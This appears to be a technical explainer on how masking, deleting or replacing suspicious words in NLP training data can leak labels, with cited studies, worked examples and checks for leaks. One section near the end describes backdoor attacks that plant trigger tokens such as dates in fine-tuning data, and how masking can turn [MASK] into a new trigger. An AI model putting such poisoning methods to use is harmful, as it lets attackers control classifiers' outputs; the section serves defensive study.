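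The words left around the gap were quite informative. The best system reached an F1 score of 71%, and a simple baseline that used only single words and word pairs reached 60%. People recruited online scored 45% on a sample of 900 tweets. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have picked up regularities that people don't use, such as the function words next to the gap. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because only the systems had learned from over 150,000 labelled tweets.

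The winning entry shows that a model can fill such gaps well enough to help it classify the text. Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (2018), in *Amobee at IEST 2018*, trained a language model on many tweets and used it to estimate the probability of each emotion for the missing word. These estimates were one of several parts of their system. Some gaps were easy to fill. For example, every team correctly predicted anger for a tweet asking to borrow the first "fast and [MASK]", a film whose title ends in "furious".

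The most striking cue, "un" directly before the placeholder, came from a bug. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2018), in *IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, plotted their system's internal summaries of the test tweets and found a separate cluster of only joy tweets, all with this pattern. In the training data, 5,822 of the 5,827 tweets with the pattern were labeled joy, as were 1,115 of 1,116 in the test data. The system classified all 1,115 correctly but misclassified the one exception, which had originally contained "unsurprised".

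The organisers' program probably didn't check for a space before an emotion word, so it found "happy" inside "unhappy", replaced those five letters and recorded the emotion as joy. About a fifth of the tweets labelled joy contain the pattern, and many of their authors were presumably unhappy. The systems learned to associate a negated placeholder with joy, the opposite of what a reader would conclude. By the earlier formula, with joy's share of the training data as the chance level, the pattern has a z-score of about 160, compared with 68 for "is sleeping" in SNLI.

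The bug doesn't explain the high scores, though. The pattern occurs in under 4% of the test tweets. A single copy of Balazs and colleagues' model found 80.5% of the joy tweets, and leaving out those with the pattern would lower this to about 75%, which is still higher than for any other emotion.

The goal of this competition was to recover the missing emotion, so systems were supposed to infer it from context. The same ability is a problem for someone who has masked "sleeping" to stop a classifier from using it. The "un" pattern is a problem in either case, and it is easy to reproduce. In any dataset, a program that masks "happy" wherever those letters occur would turn "unhappy" into "un" followed by the mask.

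### When the label decides what to mask

So far, the masking program has not used the label. If it does, masking can add information about the label, and the data processing inequality no longer applies. For example, someone might mask "sleeping" only in contradictions, where it agrees with the correct label and the classifier can use it as a shortcut. They might leave it in the other examples, where it suggests the wrong label, because those examples seem to teach the classifier not to rely on the word. In this constructed example, "sleeping" occurs in 100 hypotheses.

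| Token | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" before masking | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| [MASK] after masking | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| "sleeping" after masking | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Masking has turned an imperfect cue for contradiction into a perfect one. Every example with the mask is now a contradiction, and no example with a visible "sleeping" is. For a classifier that uses only this token, the average uncertainty about the label falls from 0.92 bits to 0.20.

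The same thing can happen less obviously when software chooses the words. Many attribution methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, score each word by how much it supports a particular label. Someone could score the words against the correct label and mask those that support it most. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied the closely related practice of keeping the top-scoring words and hiding the rest. They proved that a selection made with the correct label can predict that label better than the complete input does. The selection hides evidence against the correct label, so the label looks more certain than it is. In their illustration, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on notes that include "denies chest pain". Hiding "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

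They also proved that a selection based on the input alone can't beat the complete input on average, although an individual case can still look more certain than it should. The proof covers selections that use a model's predicted label, because the prediction is computed from the input. This suggests using the predicted label instead of the correct one when masking by attribution scores, but the proof takes the model as given. A model trained on the same examples may have memorised many of their labels, and its predictions would then be almost as revealing as the labels themselves. Getting the scores from a model that has never seen the example would avoid this.

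A program without access to the label can still pass it on if it is good at inferring the label from the input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses which parts of the input to show, and a predictor names the class from those parts. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor named the digit with 96.0% accuracy when the selector showed only one pixel per image. The value of a single pixel can't identify a digit, so the information came from the pixel's position. The selector had recognised the digit and shown a pixel in a position that the predictor had learned to associate with it.

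Jethani and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal when the input determines the class, there are at least as many input features as classes, and the training objective penalises showing more features. Under these conditions, the optimal selector never shows more than one feature. To evaluate such methods, they propose training a separate predictor on randomly chosen masks. Random masks carry no information about the class, so this predictor has to learn from the visible pixels themselves.

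Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this kind of leak for selections made from the input alone, without the correct label. A selection "encodes" the label if, for some visible values, knowing that exactly these parts were selected changes the probability of the label:

p(y | visible values, selection) ≠ p(y | visible values)

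They imagine software that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, yet anyone who notices which one appears can diagnose the patient as accurately as the software.

Their definition applies directly to masked text, where the unmasked words are the visible values. In "The man is not [MASK]", a reader can see that the missing word was on the list. If sentences of this form are contradictions more often when their last word is on the list, the masking encodes the label. By this standard, masking nearly any list of words that correlate with a label will encode it to some degree, even when the program that applies the list has no access to the label. Masking words at random, or always masking the same position, does not encode the label.

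The definition also raises doubts about asking a language model to choose which words to mask in each text. Puli and colleagues had Llama 3, a model from Meta, judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model also had to list every word its judgement depended on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. Its choice of adjective therefore contained information from the sentence it left out. The experiment tested explanations, not masking, but a model's choice of words to mask could reveal how it interpreted the text in the same way.

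### When there is no mask

If a mask is evidence for one label, its absence is evidence for the others. How much this matters depends on how common masks are. For example, a constructed dataset might have 1,000 hypotheses per label, with masks in 500 contradictions, 100 entailments and 100 neutral hypotheses. Only 21.7% of the 2,300 hypotheses without a mask would be contradictions, compared with 33.3% of the whole dataset. With the 180 masks from the pooling example, the figure would be 31.9%, which is too close to 33.3% to matter much.

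The absence of the mask symbol matters most when someone masks the training data but not the texts the classifier is later used on. Ramponi and Tonelli make a good case that a symbol missing from those later texts can absorb a cue harmlessly, but their argument depends on what the classifier has learned about texts without the symbol.

A very simple classifier shows why. Suppose it scores contradiction against entailment using only the presence of a mask:

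score = b + w × (1 if there is a mask, 0 if not)

The score is the logarithm of the odds. Fitted to the constructed data, b is ln(500/900) = −0.59, and w is ln(500/100) − b = 2.20. The weight w captures the cue, as Ramponi and Tonelli intend, and has no effect on text without masks. But b still applies to every text. It should be zero because the two labels are equally common, and its negative value will make the classifier predict contradiction too rarely. A full-sized network has many other features to use, so the bias may be much weaker. Adjusting b on original, unmasked text could also correct it. The grammatical cues are harder to fix because the classifier may attach part of the weight of "not [MASK]" to "not" alone, and "not" will occur in the texts it has to classify.

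The hate speech results fit both accounts. When Ramponi and Tonelli masked identity words, false alarms on harmless posts that mention minorities fell sharply. This should happen if the symbol absorbed the cue, but also if the classifier learned that posts without a mask are usually harmless and became less likely to flag anything. The lower F1 score in the Stormfront test could come from this general drop in flagging, or from the loss of words that helped the classifier recognise hate. Posts that contain no identity words could provide a test. If masking shifted the classifier's starting point, it should flag fewer of those as well.

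Also masking texts when the classifier is in use would remove this mismatch. Masked and unmasked texts would then occur in about the same proportions as in training, and b and w would both apply as fitted. But every cue that involves the mask would stay active, including the pooled symbol and "not [MASK]", and using these cues would raise the classifier's score on held-back data from the same source. Label-dependent masking is impossible on new texts, because it requires the labels that the classifier is supposed to predict.

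Some developers mask flagged words only part of the time. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025), a paper on classifying social media posts about disasters, randomly replaces flagged words with [MASK] during training, so the classifier trains on the same words both hidden and visible. In the constructed dataset, hiding half of the flagged words would raise the share of contradictions among unmasked hypotheses from 21.7% to 28.3%, much closer to the correct 33.3%. However, 71% of the hypotheses with a mask would still be contradictions, and the other half of the flagged words would be visible again.

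## Choosing between deletion, masking and replacement

Most of these leaks depend on a visible mask. A developer can avoid using one by deleting the word, replacing it with a random word, or infilling, where a language model usually picks a plausible substitute. A typed placeholder such as [PERSON] is a compromise that keeps some of the word's meaning but is still visible. The edits that produce the most natural text are also the most likely to make the label wrong.

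### One hypothesis, five edits

In a constructed example, the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping on a bench" contradicts the premise "A woman is reading on a bench". The flagged word is "sleeping".

| Edit | Hypothesis after the edit | What a classifier can still pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A woman is on a bench | nothing that points to an edit |
| Masking | A woman is [MASK] on a bench | a listed word stood here |
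| Typed placeholder | A woman is [ACTIVITY] on a bench | a listed word for an activity stood here |
| Random word | A woman is copper on a bench | a word that doesn't fit |
| Infilling | A woman is sitting on a bench | the new word |

Deletion leaves a grammatical sentence here, but the premise now entails it. If the label stays at contradiction, the classifier trains on a mislabeled example. In other sentences, deletion breaks the grammar. "Nobody is sleeping" becomes "is sleeping" without its first word, and the missing subject reveals the edit almost as clearly as a mask would.

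The mask and the typed placeholder don't add a false claim to the hypothesis, but they leave too little information to determine the label. Using random words avoids giving the classifier a single symbol to associate with a label, but BERT was pretrained to predict words from their context, so it can probably detect that "copper" is out of place. Infilling is the hardest edit to detect, but its effect on the label depends on the new word. "Dancing" would keep the contradiction, but "sitting" probably would not. All five edits are much safer for words like "Spielberg", which can change without affecting the correct label.

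*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared deletion, substitution and two kinds of generated rewrite as ways to remove references to a sensitive attribute, such as a religion. A good edit had to be fluent, keep the label and stay close to the original meaning. Deletion succeeded mostly on easy texts. When deletion produced a good edit, substitution also did in 98.5% of cases.

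### Deletion against masking in hate speech data

Ramponi and Tonelli compared deletion and masking on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Stormfront and Gab, a social network with little moderation. They scored each of BERT's tokens by its PMI with the hateful label, averaged the rescaled scores across platforms and had two annotators sort the top 200. This produced two lists of spurious tokens. One has 40 identity words, such as "muslim", "women" and "gay". The other has 82 tokens, including words such as "people", "country" and "yeah" and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", which appear because BERT splits rare words into pieces.

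The researchers fine-tuned BERT after deleting or masking the words on one list in the training data, and left the test posts unchanged. The table shows results for training on Twitter and testing on Stormfront, averaged over three training runs. False alarms are the share of harmless posts containing a listed identity word that the classifier flagged as hateful.

| Edit to the training posts | False alarms | F1 |
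|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 67.7 |
| Identity words deleted | 21.7% | 67.0 |
| Identity words masked | 11.6% | 63.1 |
| Other tokens deleted | 54.2% | 65.8 |
| Other tokens masked | 36.9% | 67.1 |

Deleting the identity words barely lowered F1, while masking them lowered it by more than four points. But the drop from masking was unusually large for this pair of platforms. On average over all twelve combinations with different training and test platforms, deletion lowered false alarms from 23.6% to 17.2% and F1 from 64.0 to 62.6, while masking lowered false alarms to 11.8% and F1 to 62.0. Masking is therefore the better default for identity words if false alarms are the main concern.

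The 54.2% is harder to explain. Deleting the other tokens raised false alarms on all three unfamiliar platforms when the classifier had trained on Twitter, but changed them by less than three points when it had trained elsewhere. The increase may occur because deleting words shifts their predictive weight to neighbouring words, which is why Ramponi and Tonelli preferred masks. If those neighbours include "muslim" or "women", the classifier would raise more false alarms. The list itself may also contribute, because it contains "racism", "genocide" and "murdered", which could be useful evidence, and because deleting "-ed" and "-ing" garbles the tense of some verbs.

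Masking identity words may reduce false alarms partly because the classifier takes the absence of a mask as a sign that a post is harmless, but Ramponi and Tonelli did not test this. Their results for the other list are weak evidence against it, because masking those tokens mostly raised false alarms slightly when the classifier had trained on Reddit or Stormfront. But the word endings on that list occur in all kinds of posts, so the absence of their mask would be a weaker sign of whether a post is hateful.

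### Proxies for the deleted words

Deletion also leaves proxies, remaining words that carry much the same information as the deleted ones. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They deleted first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and titles such as "Mrs", then tested whether other classifiers could still infer gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a simple word-based classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The words the network relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother".

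Deletion did narrow the gaps between how often the occupation classifiers recognised men and women in the same job, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But some large gaps remained, and they still tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the occupation. The neural network also gave more attention to "women" after the deletion than before, which suggests that it had switched to that word as a proxy. So many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider deleting them all unfeasible.

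De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave biographies containing "she" to the network trained without the word. That network gave "she" much more attention than the one trained with it. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a network treat a word missing from its training data like similar words that were included. This weakens the case for editing only the training data, since a classifier may still respond to a word that never appeared there. BERT also starts from pretrained vectors, so masking could have the same problem. However, attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a prediction.

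Proxies can be much stronger in longer texts. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from the nursing notes of nearly 58,000 patients at two hospitals, then trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. The best models reached an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random White patient, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the proxies were illnesses more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anaemia. Others, such as "bruising" and "reddened" for White patients, may mean that nurses miss these symptoms on darker skin. At the first hospital, the AUC was still 0.73 after the 25 most predictive words for each race were removed.

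People may not notice such proxies. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the edited notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. Their accuracy can't be compared fairly with the models' accuracy, because the model had misclassified four of the ten notes and had low confidence on two others. But the result suggests that reading the edited text is a poor way to check whether the information is gone.

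Finally, they simulated the harm that proxies could do. They invented a treatment that eligible White patients received more often than eligible Black patients, and trained a classifier on the edited notes to recommend it. When the gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the classifier's recommendations differed by 3 points, and when the gap was 30 points, they differed by nearly 10, so removing the race words left about a third of the bias in place.

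Masking also leaves all these proxies in the text. If Ramponi and Tonelli are right that a mask absorbs predictive weight, a classifier might rely on the proxies less, but neither of these studies tested masks.

### Placeholders that name a type

A typed placeholder is useful when the kind of word matters but the word itself shouldn't. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes replacing every identity word with a single IDENTITY token, which it calls blindness. If the same replacement happens when the classifier is in use, swapping one group's name for another cannot change the prediction. But the classifier then can't tell which group was named, even where the correct label depends on it. Other words can also still act as proxies for the group, such as "church" in "Christians go to church".

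The best evidence on typed placeholders comes from fact verification, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, found 34 statements containing "American Author" in their data, 31 of which had the same label. To stop a classifier from learning such links, they used software to find names, dates and numbers and replace them with their types. One of their claims shows what happens to the grammar:

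- original: "With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service."
- deletion: "With, the entered commercial service."
- plain types: "With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service."
- numbered types: "With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service."

The numbers show when the claim and the evidence mention the same thing. If Singapore Airlines appears in both, it becomes "organization-c1" in both. But the software makes mistakes. It recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the labels no longer linked the two mentions.

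Suntwal and colleagues trained a 2016 attention-based network on one of two datasets, FEVER or the Fake News Challenge, and tested it on the other. In *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021) repeated the experiment with BERT, using more specific, numbered types. The table shows accuracy on the dataset not used for training.

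| Model and training text | FEVER to Fake News | Fake News to FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 network, original text | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| 2016 network, deletion | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| 2016 network, plain types | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| 2016 network, numbered types | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| BERT, original text | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| BERT, specific numbered types | 54.3% | 63.0% |

(The 41.2% is calculated from the improvement that Suntwal and colleagues report.)

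Deletion gave the older network its lowest accuracy in both transfer directions. Replacing words with plain type tags worked better than deletion but worse than leaving the text alone, although Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking methods improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Accuracy rose above that of the unmasked text when the tags were numbered, which makes sense because checking a claim requires knowing whether the evidence is about the same people and things. But numbered tags also preserve a possible shortcut, since a classifier could learn to predict "supports" whenever the tags match.

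With BERT, the numbered types lowered accuracy by 14.7 and 10.2 points. Mithun and colleagues think the placeholders remove too much information. Replacing "China" with a country tag, for example, hides that the evidence concerns an Asian country. BERT probably loses more than the older network because it learned a lot about such names in pretraining. Mithun and colleagues recovered the loss by using a second model, trained on the original text, to guide the first. On held-back data from the same dataset, the types lowered BERT's accuracy by only 2.2 points for FEVER and 0.2 for the Fake News Challenge, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop.

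Typed placeholders can also preserve the cue they were meant to hide. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) searched 20,000 SNLI hypotheses, half entailments and half contradictions, for patterns made of word classes. One pattern was a noun, then a form of "be", then a word from a group that includes "outside" and "outdoors". It indicated entailment with 97% precision. A placeholder reserved for that group would keep the pattern and might make it easier to learn. A broader type, such as [PLACE], would also cover words like "kitchen" and "office", which should weaken the cue.

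### Infilling with a language model

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, used infilling to balance the labels that go with each suspicious feature. Their method, PDD, relies on a ready-made language model and needs no special training to generate text. Suppose "nobody" occurs too often in contradictions. PDD treats the examples containing it in two ways:

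- In a contradiction, it masks "nobody" and some other words, has the language model fill the gaps, and replaces the original example with the result.
- In an example with a label that is too rare for "nobody", it keeps the word, masks and refills some of the others, and adds the result as a new example.

It continues until the word's z-score for every label is between −20 and 20, a looser standard than the cutoff of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used.

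To preserve the label, PDD puts "Yes" (entailment), "Maybe" (neutral) or "No" (contradiction) between the premise and the hypothesis before filling the gaps. The language model produces several versions, and a BERT classifier trained on the original data selects the one for which it is most confident of the correct label. In one example, "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps" become "He is awake" and "He sleeps", which still contradict each other.

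A BERT classifier trained on the edited data was more accurate on three out-of-distribution tests, rising from 63.3% to 69.0% on HANS, from 58.1% to 62.5% on Symmetric FEVER and from 35.8% to 42.3% on PAWS. Accuracy also rose slightly on ordinary MultiNLI, from 84.7% to 85.1%, but fell from 91.3% to 89.4% on the Quora question pairs. The edited MultiNLI has about 50% more examples than the original, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement. One standard way of adding examples raised accuracy on HANS by only 1.5 points, and another slightly lowered it.

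These results are weaker evidence about single words than they seem, because PDD also targets word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. Without the step for single words, accuracy on HANS would have been only 1.4 points lower, out of a total gain of 5.7.

Infilling often makes the label wrong. Without the BERT filter, accuracy on HANS dropped to 57.0%, well below that of a classifier trained on the unedited data. Even with the filter, one example from Guo and colleagues pairs the premise "They were cleaning the pace all right" with the hypothesis "They are pushing the car" and is labelled entailment. Another contains the garbled phrase "can be expecteded her to cause".

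The safeguards could also create new cues. The "Yes" or "No" gives the language model the correct label, so its choice of words may reveal that label to the classifier. The filter learned from the original data, so it may be more confident about versions that contain the old cues and favour them. Both risks are inferences. PDD only checks the features on its list, so it could miss other cues. A developer could avoid the first risk by hiding the label from the language model and having people relabel the results, but this would be expensive for hundreds of thousands of examples.

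### Planted trigger words

Sometimes an attacker has put the suspicious word in the data. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied this risk for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They inserted a token, such as a date, into training examples with one label. Even one inserted token per example could be enough to make the classifier predict that label for nearly any text containing the token. Heavier injections also affected a model with 24 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to models as small as BERT.

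Rewriting the data with a language model was only a partial defence. It removed stray markup but often kept dates and country names, which look like ordinary content.

Typed placeholders could make this kind of attack worse. Suppose an attacker inserts a different date into each of 300 positive film reviews, and dates occur naturally in another 50 positive and 50 negative ones. Each planted date appears too rarely to look suspicious. If a program replaces every date with [DATE], 350 of the 400 reviews containing [DATE] will be positive, and the placeholder will have a z-score of 15.

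Masking works no better when the attacker has also changed the labels. In another constructed example, an attacker inserts the made-up word "zorb" into 500 negative reviews and labels them positive. The developer notices the word and masks it but keeps the labels. All 500 negative reviews now contain [MASK] and are still labeled positive, so the classifier learns to associate [MASK] with positive reviews. If the program also masks texts when the classifier is in use, the attacker can still type "zorb", which the program will replace with the new trigger, [MASK].

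Deletion is a better repair for the text, because "zorb" wasn't in the original sentences and removing it restores them. If the attacker left the labels alone, as in the experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues, deletion undoes the attack completely. Otherwise, 500 negative reviews still have positive labels, and the developer has to correct those labels or discard the reviews.

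## Testing the edited data before training

Before training the final classifier, a developer can check the edited data for leaks. Confirming that the flagged words are gone isn't enough, though recent work sometimes does little more. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the sensitive documents among 16,000 American diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks (*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, 2026). Many cables contained their own label, in phrases like "this cable is classified SECRET" or in letter codes such as "(S)" at the start of a paragraph. The researchers deleted these markers. A simple word-based classifier was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables and 86.3% on the cleaned ones.

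The researchers then looked up the 15 most typical words of each class, found only ordinary vocabulary and concluded that classifiers now had to rely on content. But this check only shows that the markers themselves are gone. They also trained a classifier on document length alone. It did much worse than the others, so they decided that length was not a reliable proxy for sensitivity. But the median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median non-sensitive one has 64, so length could still help a classifier that also uses other cues.

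The five checks in the table are more thorough. The two counts take minutes, while the other three require training extra classifiers.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask count | masks that go with one label | position and neighbouring words | a z-score above the cutoff |
| Neighbour count | pairs such as "not [MASK]" | longer patterns and rare ones | any pair above the cutoff |
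| Mask-pattern classifier | number and position of masks | cues in the words | higher accuracy than from text length alone |
| Context classifier | combinations of words near a mask | words further away | higher accuracy than from words around random positions |
| Random-mask comparison | cues that survive anywhere in the text | leaks through the number of masks | accuracy as high as with random masks |

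An invented dataset shows how these tests work. It has 3,000 NLI hypotheses of about eight words each, with 1,000 for each label. The developer lists 30 suspicious words, ten associated with each label, and masking them puts exactly one mask in each of 900 hypotheses.

### Counting masks and their neighbours

For the mask count, the developer treats [MASK] as an ordinary word and computes its z-score for each label. It occurs in 310 contradictions, 295 entailments and 295 neutral hypotheses. The highest z-score is 0.7, for contradiction, so the dataset passes easily. This is expected because the list has the same number of words for each label, and their associations cancel out.

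The neighbour count repeats the calculation for the mask together with the word before it:

| Word before the mask | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 90 | 15 | 15 | 9.7 |
| "will" | 10 | 20 | 70 | 7.8 |
| "is" or "are" | 110 | 130 | 110 | 1.5 |
| any other word | 100 | 130 | 100 | 2.3 |
| all masks | 310 | 295 | 295 | 0.7 |

If the developer tests 200 such patterns, the Bonferroni correction gives a cutoff of about 3.9. "Not [MASK]" and "will [MASK]" both score far above it, so the dataset fails the test.

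The developer should also count the word after the mask and any negation earlier in the sentence. It helps to group words with the same function, such as negations ("not", "never", "n't"), future markers ("will", "going to") and past-tense auxiliaries ("was", "had"), because each may be too rare to reach the cutoff alone. Counting the words next to the mask would have exposed the "un" bug in the emotion tweets immediately.

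A high z-score doesn't prove that masking created the problem. Suppose "not" also comes before an unmasked word in 80 hypotheses, of which 40 are contradictions. Contradictions then make up 50% of those hypotheses, compared with 75% of the ones where "not" comes before a mask. Chance would rarely produce that difference, so "not [MASK]" is a stronger cue than "not" before an unmasked word. If both shares were 75%, "not" would be a problem even without masking.

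Some pairs also predict a label for good reason. Gardner and colleagues tested pairs of a verb and a preposition, in a task where a program decides which part of a sentence a phrase describes. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. Many pairs were near or above the cutoff. One of the most predictive was "have" with "of", which they don't consider an artifact because English grammar leaves almost no choice of label.

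### Classifiers for the mask pattern and the context

The developer builds a mask-pattern classifier by replacing every unmasked word with the same dummy symbol and training on the result. For example, "The man is not [MASK]" becomes four dummy symbols and a mask. The classifier can use only the number of masks, their positions and the length of the text.

In the invented dataset, the mask is the last word in 180 contradictions, 100 entailments and 110 neutral hypotheses. A classifier that learned this pattern perfectly would label 36.0% of all hypotheses correctly, only slightly more than the 33.3% expected from guessing, because 70% of them have no mask. On the 900 with a mask, it would get 41.7% right, compared with 34.4% for always choosing contradiction. With 900 examples the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so this difference is a real leak, even though it barely shows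 in the overall figure.

In the best-known result from such a classifier, Rong and colleagues got almost 80% accuracy from the shapes of masks on photos. Text gives a classifier far fewer mask patterns to learn from. An eight-word hypothesis with at most one mask has nine possible patterns, while each of those photos has 1,024 pixels that could be masked.

This check can mislead if part of the input stays visible. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used masking to test whether text length alone predicts the label in several datasets. With every word masked, length did not predict the label of film reviews. On SNLI, RoBERTa still labelled 71% of the pairs correctly, because the researchers had masked only one sentence of each pair and left the hypothesis readable.

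The other mistake is to score the classifier on its own training data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a tenth of each beer review, selected by a network that was not rewarded for finding informative words. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but generalised poorly to new ones. A classifier trained on whole reviews got only about 58% of the same fragments right. Liu and colleagues conclude that selecting words can create a correlation with the label even in clean data. However, the 58% may be low partly because the second classifier was not trained on fragments. Memorisation could also explain much of the 95%, so only accuracy on held-back texts counts as evidence of a leak.

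A context classifier sees only the mask and the two words on either side, with all remaining words replaced by dummies. Suppose it labels 55% of the 900 masked hypotheses correctly. The developer should compare this with a second classifier trained on the words around a randomly chosen position in the same hypotheses, rather than with guessing, because ordinary words in a hypothesis also predict its label. If the second classifier gets 45%, the words near the masks are unusually informative. The word before the mask would account for some of the difference, since on its own it could give at most 46.7%. The rest might come from longer phrases such as "not even [MASK]", or from proxies such as "in bed" that were already in the text before masking.

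Deletion and infilling leave no symbol to search for, but the program can record the position of every edit so that the developer can examine the surrounding words. The developer can also train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT on five datasets. They used three versions of each text: the original, only the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and the text without those tokens. BERT had to identify the version and, for edited texts, also the label that another classifier had predicted. Its accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%, compared with a third for always answering "original".

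These figures overstate how visible a light edit would be. A text reduced to a tenth of its tokens is easy to recognise, and BERT could often infer the predicted label from the remaining words. The figures do show that heavy deletion is easy to detect even without a mask symbol. Results on images suggest that infilling would be harder to detect. Rong and colleagues trained a network to find replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes when all the replacements had the same colour, but far more when each was a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels with a little noise added.

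### Comparing with random masks

For the last check, the developer masks randomly chosen words in a second copy of the original text, using the same number of masks in each hypothesis as in the first masked version. They train a separate hypothesis-only classifier on each version and test it on held-back text masked the same way. If the listed words were important cues, hiding them should lower accuracy more than hiding random words does.

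In the invented dataset, accuracy on the 900 affected hypotheses is 70% with the original text, 67% with random masks and 69% with the listed words masked. The 2-point difference between the two kinds of mask could be chance, so the developer should repeat the comparison with several sets of random masks. But masking the listed words should have lowered accuracy more than random masking did, and it didn't. Either the masks reveal what they replaced, or other words carry the same information. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the other checks should come first. It also cannot detect a leak through the number of masks, because each text has the same number in both masked versions.

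This check comes from research on attribution scores, which rate how important each part of an input is to a classifier. If the scores are correct, removing the highest-rated parts should hurt the classifier more than removing random parts. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this on photos by replacing pixels with the average colour and training new networks on the result. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, an existing network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar grey pixels and not from missing information. For the same reason, a developer who gives masked text to a classifier trained on ordinary text learns very little about what the masks have removed.

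Hooker and colleagues also found that removing the pixels ranked highest by three common attribution methods hurt the retrained networks' performance less than removing random pixels, and concluded that these methods were no better than guessing. Rong and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the new network could infer what had been removed from the shape of the removed area. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The two rankings should roughly agree, but their correlation was −0.01 with a uniform fill colour. It rose to 0.61 with the less visible fill, which is good evidence that this leakage had distorted the earlier comparisons.

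Madsen and colleagues applied the method to text, using [MASK] and eight datasets. Text posed a further problem because several words can indicate the same label. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it," masking "great" achieves little because "liked" also indicates a positive review. They therefore masked 10% of the words at a time, retrained the model, and computed new attribution scores before masking more. A developer with a fixed word list can do something similar by rerunning the word statistics after masking and checking which remaining words rank highest.

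Madsen and colleagues summarised each test in a score that is 0% if masking the supposedly important words harms the classifier's performance no more than random masking, and negative if it does less harm. On SNLI, the attribution method integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with an older recurrent network. A negative score can mean that the method picked unimportant words, but it can also mean that the masking leaked the correct label, which could happen because words were scored against that label. They saw this leakage mostly in artificial question-answering data and think that it affects real text less. Masking a fixed list of words should leak even less, because it hides a word wherever it occurs.

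Retraining for every comparison takes a lot of computation. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked text in the fine-tuning, so that one model can handle both chosen and random masks. Such a model could also help check edited data. If its training masks were random, it could not have learned from them that the developer's masks go with particular labels. Suppose it gets 64% of the 900 hypotheses right with the listed words masked, while the classifier trained on those masks gets 69%. Part of the 5-point gap probably comes from the masks leaking the label. This use is an inference, and no experiment described here has tested it on a word list.

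A small drop in accuracy would not rule out a leak. Hsia and colleagues deliberately leaked a classifier's predicted label by keeping only the ten words in each film review that were most typical of that label. A model trained on random masks was still right 83.7% of the time on these words, compared with the original classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. That drop was below their 10% threshold for suspicion. The random-mask model based its predictions on the words themselves, without using the fact that they had been chosen to fit a label.

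### Patterns that pass every check

The z-score test can miss rare patterns. If "not [MASK]" occurred in only ten hypotheses, eight of them contradictions, its z-score would be 3.1, below the cutoff of 3.9, even though the pattern would be slightly more predictive than the one that failed.

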